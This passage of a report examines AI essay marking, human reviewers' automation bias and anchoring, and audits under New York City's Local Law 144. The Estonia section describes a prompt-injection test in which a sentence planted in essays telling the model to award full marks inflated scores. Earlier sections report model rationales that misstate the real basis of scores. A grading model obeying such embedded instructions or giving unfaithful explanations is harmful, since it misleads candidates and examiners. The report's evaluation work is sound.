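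The evidence for their conclusion that SHAP is substantially more faithful is weaker than it sounds. Deleting the sentences chosen to explain a scorer's own scores changed those scores by an average of about 0.018 of a point per deletion for the BERT-type models and 0.017 for the language models. The largest change, 0.039, was for a language model, Qwen3 235B. SHAP's advantage appears when the BERT-type models are tested by deleting sentences that language models chose, but those sentences were never meant to explain the BERT-type models' scores. None of the scorers was very accurate either. The best had an average error of 0.96, the same as guessing the middle score every time.

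The two methods disagreed about which sentences mattered, and their lists of ten typically shared only one or two. A teacher who received both explanations would read about largely different moments in the same lesson.

### Inside 25 language models

A rationale that gives separate reasons for content, organisation and language implies that the model judged them separately. *Inside the Scorer* tests something close to this by examining the activations of 25 open models, the numbers that pass through a network as it processes text, while the models scored answers from a Taiwanese test of academic English.

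| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the activations contain information about quality? | Predict the human overall score from them | Better than chance in all 25 models for the longest task, 22 for the middle one and 9 for the shortest |
| Do the rubric traits look different inside the model? | Compare good answers with copies damaged on one trait | Partly distinct in the two longer tasks, not in the shortest |
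| Does each trait control the score separately? | Strengthen one trait's signal and watch the score | Hardly at all |

For the second test, another language model damaged one trait at a time, such as grammar or cohesion, in 26 strong answers. The difference between the scoring model's activations for the original and damaged versions gave a "direction" for that trait. In the third test, the researchers added these directions to the activations while the model scored a damaged answer. If the model scored traits separately, adding the grammar direction should have raised the score of an answer with damaged grammar much more than adding the vocabulary direction did.

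Five of the six directions raised the score, but the matching direction raised it by only 0.0074 of a point more than a mismatched one, or about 2% of the effect. The direction for relevance of argument, probably the closest of the six to what an essay's content rating should measure, had no detectable effect on the score. The models seemed to rely on one general measure of quality that several traits could influence, though such a model could still write a separate paragraph of reasons for each of the six traits.

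The study has serious limits as evidence about real graders. All 25 models were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or mark essays. The largest had about 10 billion parameters, and the median correlation between the models' scores and the human ones was only 0.41. The seven that agreed best with people showed the same pattern, but none was a good marker. The study used 75 answers and one scoring prompt, and it measured changes only in the overall score, so a model trained to rate each trait might behave differently. Human raters also let a general impression affect their trait scores, and the models may have picked up that habit from human writing. The study did not examine any written rationales. Its practical lesson is that a provider that sells separate trait ratings should show that they respond to separate things.

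### What No More Marking's AI judges respond to

No More Marking, a British company, sells schools an assessment service in which judges choose the better of two pieces of writing, and many such choices produce a scale. AI now makes about 90% of the judgements and people make the rest, so that a person still sees every piece twice. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) gives the company's evidence after a year. Christodoulou and Wheadon are the company's director of education and chief executive, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

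The AI judges reportedly agree with human judges 82–83% of the time on creative writing, compared with about 85% between two humans. Pupils' results from one session to the next correlate about as well under AI judges as under human ones. The AI scores also rise with age along the curve earlier research would predict. When Christodoulou reviews the biggest disagreements, most come from human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. Christodoulou has tried to think of ways to trick the AI judges and hasn't found one.

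Christodoulou and Wheadon infer that the AI values broadly the same things in writing as people do. Their evidence is encouraging about the AI's results but doesn't show what influences its judgements. A judge could often agree with people by considering length alone. In the essays in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, human scores correlated with length at 0.73. If scores and lengths followed a normal distribution, a judge that always picked the longer essay would agree with the human ranking of about 77% of pairs. This is only a rough comparison, because the company used different essays. Older pupils also tend to write more, so the growth curve doesn't rule out a judge that relies on length.

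The company's judges are probably doing something better than judging by length, since the 18 models in that study followed length only loosely. Christodoulou and Wheadon use length as an example of how a reliable judge could be measuring the wrong thing, and they list adversarial tests among their next steps. Those tests, which use edited pairs that differ in one feature, would show much more about what the AI rewards than another year of agreement figures.

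A separate post from No More Marking describes an error that the AI judge's stated reasons could not reveal. The AI that transcribes pupils' handwriting sometimes improves the writing by adding sense that wasn't in the original, and the judge then assesses the improved version. The judge's reasons could be faithful to the text it received and still be wrong about what the pupil wrote. The company says it has a system to catch these errors. It also plans to have the AI describe the typical features of the best and weakest work after judging, which would give the company a list of claims to test.

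### Where an unfaithful rationale is still useful

Feedback doesn't have to match the actual reasons for a score. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) distinguishes feedback, which supports learning, from grading, which certifies achievement. "Develop the opposing view" may be good advice even if the opposing view had nothing to do with the score of 3. Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) accordingly rate feedback in *FeedEval* on whether it is specific, helpful and valid, not whether it caused the score. They found that better-rated feedback led to better revisions, though small language models made the revisions, not pupils. AI feedback can easily sound right, and in focus groups for a University of Cambridge report, people found it hard to tell from human feedback of the same length.

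The board should keep this advice apart from the result, because the comment about the opposing view is true and useful under the heading "How to improve your essay" but false under "Why you received a 3".

A rationale can also help someone who is going to check the essay anyway, because they can easily spot a false claim about the text. An auditor can collect the features cited in a thousand rationales and test whether each one affects the score, and should also test features that the rationales leave out.

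A board can't use an untested rationale as the explanation that European data protection law requires, because the EU court asked for the procedure and principles "actually applied". It also can't treat a thousand rationales that don't mention ethnicity as evidence that ethnicity had no effect, since the reasons given for the biased résumé decisions didn't mention it either. The rationale is a poor basis for deciding an appeal. If the candidate proves that her opposing view was adequate, she has refuted the comment, but the 3 may be right for another reason. The 3 may also be wrong even if the comment is accurate, so someone has to mark the essay again.

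AnalyticScore avoids the problem by discarding its language model's reasoning. A board with a prompted model could test each rationale before sending it, but somebody would have to edit the essay carefully. When Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model plan such edits, their quality check rejected 42% of the proposed features. Editing a single disputed essay this way could easily take longer than the ten minutes an examiner needs to mark it. The board would do better to test rationales on a sample before the exam, when it is deciding whether to show them to candidates.

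## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

An examiner who spends ten minutes on the failed essay may still not judge it independently if she has already seen the system's 3 for content. She may accept the 3 because a computer produced it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that this automation bias persists with new AI tools. Or she may disagree with the 3 but still give a mark closer to it than she would have given without seeing it, which is called anchoring.

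### Why checking a mark differs from giving one

An examiner marking an essay has to read it, compare it with the mark scheme and settle on a level. An examiner checking a mark of 3 only has to decide whether it is acceptable, and an essay on the border between 3 and 4 will usually contain enough to justify either. She can stop once she finds a reason to agree, but if she disagrees, she has to work out the right mark and perhaps defend it.

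*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how having to correct errors affects reviewers' accuracy, using 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports, one from each table. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors than the other half but also rejected fewer correct figures, so the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly the same.

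The type of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by applying the definitions in the instructions. A wrong score of 3 for content is more like a misapplied definition than a typing mistake. Examiners know their mark scheme better than these workers knew emissions rules, so they would probably catch more than 31% of such errors. A small bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference, and workers who liked AI missed more errors than workers who were sceptical of it.

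Researchers often measure anchoring by the weight a person gives to advice:

weight = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it fully. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people typically gave advice a weight of about 0.30, and family doctors assessing cancer risk gave an AI's advice a weight of about 0.54.

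Suppose the examiner would have given the failed essay 4 for content without seeing the system's score, and the board allows fractions. If she gives that score a weight of 0.30, her content mark is 3.7 and the total is 3.92. With a weight of 0.54, her mark is 3.46 and the total is 3.78. The candidate fails either way, although the examiner's original mark would have produced a passing total of 4.1. The candidate passes only if the weight is below about 0.17.

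It can be sensible for an examiner to take the system's mark into account, since averaging two independent estimates often improves on both. But if the board then averages the examiner's adjusted mark with the system's, it counts the system twice. If the examiner gives the system's mark a weight of 0.30, the system supplies 65% of the final content rating and the examiner 35%, although the board thinks each supplies half.

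Rosbach and colleagues measured both biases in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in front of them. The AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. Experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The study is small and concerns medicine, but unlike most studies of exam review, it recorded each person's judgement before they saw the AI's.

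### Teachers who saw a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for exam boards, which involved 1,339 Greek teachers and is probably the one Wonkhe cited. Each teacher saw one student's five answers, each labelled right or wrong, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved 8, and the rest saw work with only one, which deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI, then asked for the teacher's own mark.

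| Suggested mark of 5 | Average distance from the right mark: "colleague" | Average distance from the right mark: "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (the work deserved 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient (the work deserved 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the distance for the harsh mark by 0.30 of a point, or 22%. The label made no significant difference for the lenient mark. This is a concern for the failed candidate, because she is complaining that her mark was too low.

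The distances are also worrying because the teachers could work out the right mark by counting, yet they missed it by well over a point on average, whoever had supposedly suggested the 5. Anchoring probably explains part of this, but the experiment can't show how much because no teacher marked the work without a suggested mark. Some teachers may also have disagreed that four right answers out of five deserve an 8.

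The effect of the AI label on harsh marks appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although some of these group differences are uncertain. An exam board's keenest AI users might therefore be a poor choice of reviewers.

### People who screened résumés with a biased AI

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Washington, asked 528 people to choose applicants for interview. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Two qualified applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Earlier volunteers had rated the qualified résumés as about equally good. Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant therefore had to pick more people from one group than the other.

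The first round had no AI recommendations. In later rounds, the simulated AI treated the groups equally, favoured one moderately (at rates based on real language models), or recommended only members of one group. The analysis covered 1,526 rounds. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager.

| AI recommendations | Chance that a participant picked more white applicants |
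|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white applicants | 75% |
| Recommended only white applicants | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% |
| Recommended only the other group | 9% |

In the moderate condition the AI favoured white applicants about 74% of the time, so participants reproduced its bias almost exactly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them. Taking an unconscious bias test beforehand seemed to shift choices about 13% away from racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

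The 90% figure probably overstates how often people would follow an AI that recommended against a clearly better applicant. The qualified applicants were equally good, so the recommendation was an easy way to break a tie, and the participants were online workers with nothing at stake. But the tie also makes the result more useful, since real shortlists contain many near-ties. A recruiter could defend each of these choices on the merits, so reviewing one file at a time is a poor way to find the bias. Reviewers would see it only by counting the choices by group.

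### When following the machine helps

Not every study finds that people defer too much, but an experiment that reports only average accuracy can't show whether oversight works. The pathologists did better overall with AI than without it. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking required. They followed suggestions from a model that was right 95% of the time, and became more accurate. People who follow a system that is more accurate than they are will improve on average, but a reviewer who follows every suggestion catches none of the errors that an exam board employs reviewers to catch.

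The choice of participants also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. This is a fair reason to expect examiners to do better than the people who screened résumés, although the Greek teachers were also experts and marking is their job.

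Warning people about AI errors may help a little. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of the people who had received a warning later reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of those who had not. But noticing that a system makes errors is easier than correcting the right outputs, and the two groups' estimates of how often the system erred did not differ significantly.

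### Whether explanations improve the reviewer's decision

The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed, and little of it comes from marking. Wilson and colleagues review some studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI and others in which the effect depended on the type of explanation. Explanations seem more valuable when the task is hard. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Spitzer and others in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

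Goulas and colleagues did not show teachers any explanations for the AI's marks. Teachers' views of the AI's ability accounted for their deference to its harsh marks, but their sense that they understood the reasoning behind the marks did not. This evidence is weak because the researchers asked about these views only after the teachers had finished marking, but it raises the possibility that a fluent explanation would increase deference by making the AI seem more able. A registered experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, was designed to test how explanations affect schoolteachers' use of suggested grades, but its registry entry still listed it as in development in October 2025.

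An explanation is most likely to help if the reviewer can check it faster than she can re-mark the essay, as with AnalyticScore's labels. A comment that is true of the essay but didn't determine the score is more dangerous, because checking it will reassure her even if the score is wrong. Until someone tests this on examiners, a board would be wise to show the model's reasons only after the reviewer has recorded her own mark.

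### Estonia's nationwide essays

Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested AI marking on essays from Estonia's 2024 trial of digital exams. They obtained 1,559 essays and analysed the 1,545 that two people had marked, 781 from year 9 and 764 from year 12. The official mark scheme has nine criteria, each worth 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 27. The researchers gave the models one criterion at a time so that a judgement on spelling could not affect the one on argument. They compared each AI total with the average of the two human totals.

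| Model | Average bias | Average error | Totals within the "human range" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 9: o4-mini | 0.0 | 2.7 | 68% |
| Year 9: GPT-4o | +0.5 | 2.7 | 67% |
| Year 9: GPT-4.1 | +1.7 | 2.9 | 64% |
| Year 9: Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.1 | 3.0 | 61% |
| Year 9: Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.7 | 4.2 | 46% |
| Year 12: Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.7 | 3.4 | 55% |
| Year 12: GPT-4.1 | +4.7 | 5.0 | 36% |

Karjus and colleagues conclude that the models matched human accuracy, "always staying within the human score range". But by their own figures, even the best model fell outside that range on about a third of year 9 essays. The range is also generous, because it runs from the sum of the lower human mark on each criterion to the sum of the higher one. If one examiner's marks on the nine criteria alternate 1, 2, 1 and so on, and the other's alternate 2, 1, 2, their totals are 13 and 14, but the range runs from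 9 to 18.

The results are respectable for older models working in a small language without training on marked essays. On some criteria, such as vocabulary, the models' errors were close to the examiners' deviation from the examiners' average mark. A simpler engine that used measurable features did better than the language models on punctuation and some other language criteria. GPT-4.1's bias in year 12 is the bigger problem for reviewers. A mark of 18 for an essay worth 14 may look plausible on its own, and a reviewer could approve hundreds of such marks without noticing that they were all too high. Prompting the model to be stricter barely changed the bias.

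The researchers also took 100 essays and added a sentence to each telling the model to award full marks. This raised the average total score by 6.4 points, and one essay gained 16. The researchers expect a human would probably catch such a trick. That is surely true of a reviewer who opens the essay, but one who sees only the score might miss it.

The study proposes a workflow in which people write the mark scheme, mark a test set, choose the models and make the final decision on each essay. In one version, a human and a machine both mark each essay, and large disagreements go to a moderator. In another, the machine marks first and people review borderline or disputed essays. Both versions are sensible, but the study tested neither. It compared the models' marks with marks that people had already given, which tests the models' scoring. Nobody reviewed a machine's mark, so the study provides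 no evidence about the human oversight on which its conclusion relies.

### Where to put the reviewer

| Design | Which essays reach a person? | Does she see the machine's mark first? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second marking | All | No |
| Review of low-confidence cases | Those the system flags | Usually |
| Review on appeal | Those whose candidates complain | Often |
| Audit sample | A random share | The board can hide it |

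Blind second marking has the best evidence. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes a study in which four experienced teachers marked essay answers from 290 biology scripts. Their marks correlated at 0.64 on average, rising to 0.84 for averages of two teachers' marks. Another study in the review found that adding a second marker improved reliability more than adding a third or fourth.

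Human reviewers have to mark blind, without seeing the earlier mark. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, had two senior examiners re-mark 200 scripts, half of which still carried the original marks and comments. A later Cambridge study, *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, found that second marks agreed more with the first marks when examiners could see the first marks. In Classical Greek, the marks on 16 scripts differed enough to need reconciling, and examiners had re-marked all 16 blind. Much of the extra agreement on scripts with visible marks probably comes from anchoring, so it is weaker evidence that the first marks were right.

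Averaging two examiners' marks partly cancels out their random errors. When a machine replaces one examiner, disagreements between the two marks may also reflect systematic differences, according to ETS guidance cited by Williamson. If the machine always marks second-language writers one level too low, averaging its mark with an accurate examiner's still leaves them half a level too low.

The rule for settling disagreements also matters. In Estonia's year 12 exam, two people mark each essay without seeing each other's marks, and a third reads it if the marks differ by more than 30%. In 2024 this happened to 8.5% of 7,672 essays. If an examiner gave the failed candidate 4.1 and the system gave her 3.5, the gap would be too small for a third reading, and the average of 3.8 would still fail her. A board should also call in a third reader whenever the two marks fall on opposite sides of the pass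 mark. It should not tell that reader which mark came from the machine, since the label alone affected the Greek teachers.

Reviewing only low-confidence cases takes much less work than reviewing every case, and *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) requires a useful grading assistant to flag uncertain or inconsistent cases. Suppose a system gets 3,000 of 60,000 essays badly wrong and flags 6,000 for review. If the flagged essays include 2,000 of the bad marks, careful reviewers can correct up to 2,000, while a random sample of 6,000 would contain about 300. If the flags are no better than chance, this advantage disappears. Agreement with human markers is specific to the model, prompt and institution, according to *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, so a board should not assume that another board's confidence threshold will work for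 its own exam. It also needs to sample unflagged essays to find mistakes the system made with high confidence.

In Estonia, 51% of 69 appeals in 2023 and 60% of 96 in 2024 led to a higher score, even though two people had already marked every essay. But only about 1% of candidates appealed, presumably those with the strongest cases or the most determination, and candidates whose marks are too high have no reason to appeal. If a board relies on appeals to catch errors, it leaves most of the checking to teenagers who don't know how the system marked them.

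### What an audit sample can find

A random sample can reveal faults that neither the system nor the candidates would report. Suppose the board re-marks 10% of scripts and a fault affects 20 of them. Each faulty script has a 90% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that at least one is in it is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If reviewers notice the fault only half the time, each faulty script has only a 5% chance of being both sampled and spotted. The chance of finding the fault falls to

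1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The last column of this table uses the 31% of definition errors that Beck's online workers caught, as a pessimistic case.

| Scripts with the fault | Reviewers always notice | Notice half the time | Notice 31% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 15% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 47% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

Sampling is good at finding common faults but nearly useless for finding a fault that affects one candidate, such as a lost page. If a fault affects 20 of 60,000 essays, the board would need to sample about 28% of all the essays to have a 95% chance of finding it with reviewers who notice it half the time, but only 14% with reviewers who always notice it. At ten minutes per essay, the smaller sample would save about 1,400 hours of reviewing.

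The formula assumes that each reviewer's chance of noticing is independent of the others'. If one person checks the whole sample and there is a 50% chance that she doesn't know what to look for, the chance of finding the 20-script fault is half of 88%, or 44%. Using several reviewers with different backgrounds would make it less likely that nobody knows what to look for.

*Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* describes hidden "seed" scripts, which a board could use to measure how often its reviewers notice errors. The board would attach wrong machine marks to some of these scripts and count how many the reviewers correct. With 100 such scripts, it could estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points. The wrong marks should include subtle errors of judgement as well as obvious ones, or the board will overestimate how often its reviewers catch errors.

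On average, a 10% sample contains two of the 20 wrongly marked scripts. If the reviewers correct only those two marks, the other 18 candidates keep their wrong marks.

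## Whether audits find faults and lead to correction

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented attempt to make organisations audit the AI systems they use to assess people. It covers hiring and promotion but not exams. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed a yearly bias audit of their screening software.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The employer must make sure an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The company that built the tool has no such duty, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the New York City agency that enforces the law. That company may still arrange an audit for its customers to share.

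The employer then posts a summary on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, and each group's selection rate and impact ratio. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must notify applicants who live in the city that it will do so and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

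Whether a tool falls under the law depends on how the employer uses it, and the employer makes that judgement itself. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The recruiter who opens only the top 50 of 1,000 files is therefore using a covered tool. An employer needs an audit if it gives the tool's score slightly more weight than a recruiter's rating, but not if it weighs the two equally.

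### What an impact ratio misses

The auditor has to compare the sexes, the ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Black women and white men. If a tool selects 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 45 of 100 in another, the second group's impact ratio is 45% / 60%, or 0.75.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no threshold. Its rules require the employer to obtain the ratio and publish it, and DCWP confirms that the law requires no particular action whatever the result. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

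These invented results show how much the ratio can hide.

| Case | First group selected | Second group selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Small employer | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.75 |
| Lenient tool | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.89 |
| Tool that picks half of all applicants at random | About 5,000 of 10,000 | About 5,000 of 10,000 | About 1.0 |
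| One employer in a shared audit | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| All employers in that audit | 510 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

A tool that picks applicants at random has an almost perfect impact ratio, but it is useless because it ignores everything in the application. The ratio compares outcomes between groups and doesn't measure whether the tool picked the right people within them. Only a validity argument could show that the tool is useless, and the law doesn't require one.

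The small employer's ratio is the same as in the original example, but the evidence is much weaker. If the tool treated both groups identically, a gap as large as 60 against 45 would turn up about 4% of the time, and a gap as large as 12 against 9 would turn up more than 40% of the time. The city has set no standard for statistical significance. Chance can also make a harmless tool look bad, since with only 100 applicants in each group, the random tool would score below 0.8 about one time in ten.

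The lenient tool comfortably meets the four-fifths threshold, although it rejects members of the second group at the first stage twice as often as members of the first group (20% versus 10%).

The last two rows follow from a rule that lets employers pool their data. An employer may rely on a shared audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The companies don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. The employer with a ratio of 0.50 can therefore publish the shared audit's ratio of 0.94.

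The audit covers only sex and ethnicity, so it would not reveal that a tool rejects older or disabled applicants. The auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary explains why and gives the group's numbers.

### Tools that output a score

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off, so there is no selection rate to calculate. The auditor instead finds the median score of all applicants, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each group's share by the highest share.

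DCWP illustrates the method with a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Among Asian women, 25% scored above the median, compared with 75% in the highest-scoring groups, which gives a ratio of 0.33. An employer could post that ratio, comply with Local Law 144 and keep using the tool. The ratio is also based on only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. If each had an even chance of scoring above it, three or fewer would do so about 7% of the time. The example has 14 such groups, so chance alone could plausibly produce a result this low in at least one of them.

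Comparing how many people in each group score above the median can miss a disparity at the top of the list, which may be the only part the employer cares about. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply, and 250 from each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the recruiter then opens the top 50 files, and 45 belong to the first group and 5 to the second, the groups' chances of being read are 9% and 1%, a ratio of 0.11. The audit would not have to report this. Holistic AI, a company that carries out these audits, raised a related problem in a January 2023 comment collected in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. It warned that scores clustered around two separate values could make the calculation misleading, but the city still adopted the median method.

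### What students found on employers' websites

*Null Compliance* (2024) is the main study of the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the public pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the results and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices in total, and only 11 employers had published both.

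Outsiders can't tell how many of the 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. An employer might not use the kind of tool the law covers, might have decided that its tool doesn't count, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have commissioned an audit and withheld the result. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer complied. Of the 26 employers that replied to them, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

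The sample was also limited largely to employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see any notices emailed afterwards.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that employers published were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Some said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

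Employers with bad results, which the public most needs to see, have the strongest motive not to publish them. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim that could cost far more.

### The comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

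Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. The city had not confirmed these violations, and one company may account for several. The 32 companies were on the list because researchers and civil liberties campaigners had found audits on their websites, so the comparison left out employers that had published nothing, where one would expect the worst breaches.

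The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received only two about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026). When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of those about such tools never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer in question. Even a working helpline would have produced few complaints, because DCWP asks people for the name and type of the tool, and an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know either.

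In June 2025, the department's commissioner told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's technology office could have helped, but the comptroller found that the department had not consulted it when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

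DCWP accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also declined to investigate fully the potential violations in the comptroller's review, though it said it might look at some of them. This last refusal is the hardest to defend, because the comptroller had already found the potential violations.

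The agency has since become much more aggressive, though mostly on other matters. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a judgment of over $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency, but no case under Local Law 144. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among Levine's priorities and advised companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. There seem to have been no widely reported penalties under the law since the comptroller's audit, although a small settlement could easily go unnoticed. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such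 tools affect employees.

### What an auditor can learn at each level of access

An auditor can complete a Local Law 144 audit using only a spreadsheet that lists each applicant's sex, ethnicity and result, but would need more information to find out why a group does badly.

| What the auditor gets | What she can establish | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and group membership | Whether groups' results differ, and by how much | Why they differ, whether the scores are sound, whether the list is complete |
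| Logs, applications and training data as well | Which version scored whom, what it received, whether past decisions it learned from were skewed | How the model combines what it receives |
| The model itself | How scores respond to controlled changes; for a readable model, the exact calculation | Whether the score predicts good work, without evidence from the job |

If the second group in the 0.75 example did worse, an auditor who sees only the outputs can't tell why. Its members may have had less relevant experience, the software may have failed to read their CVs, or the model may penalise career breaks. With the applications and logs, the auditor can compare people with similar experience and check what text the tool received. If she can also run the model, she can add or remove a career break in otherwise identical applications and see whether the score changes.

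That last test doesn't require the vendor to hand over its code. A private copy of the running system would be enough, with a guarantee that it is the version employers use. Arcuschin and colleagues found unstated biases in commercial models this way. Direct access to the model's internals adds less when nobody can interpret them, though Karvonen and Marks used it to trace bias in résumé screening. Full access is much more useful for a feature-based engine, because the auditor can see directly that length counts toward the score.

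Auditors of hiring tools rarely get that far. Most employers rent their tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's system and training data. A city can regulate employers within its borders more easily than a software company based elsewhere, so Local Law 144 makes employers responsible for the audit, although they know less about the tool than the vendor does.

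An exam board's auditor can compare the AI system's marks with those of expert examiners. Hiring audits have no exact equivalent, because an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under the city's rule, an auditor isn't independent if she helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer or vendor still chooses and pays her. The city doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

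One public commenter on the draft rule pointed out that AI auditing was becoming an industry with its own commercial interests, including pleasing large clients. Financial auditors face the same temptation, but regulators can discipline them.

The auditor and client make several choices that could favour the client before they divide 45% by 60%, a step that itself leaves little room for favouritism. They choose which months and regions the data cover, though the summary should explain any such limit. They can exclude the smallest groups. They can also decide that there are too few real records and use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. An employer that dislikes its result could commission a second audit, since it has to publish only the most recent one.

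Pollution research cited in *Null Compliance* suggests that how auditors are paid strongly affects how truthfully they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a share of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

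New York could copy all three changes by charging employers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. But Gujarat's factories had a legal limit to meet, so an accurate reading could get them into trouble with the regulator. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 would not be breaking it.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit can force a company to justify its tool, which the city's audit does not do. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to process applications. He and other applicants who have since joined the case say its AI screening discriminated against people who were Black, female, disabled or over 40.

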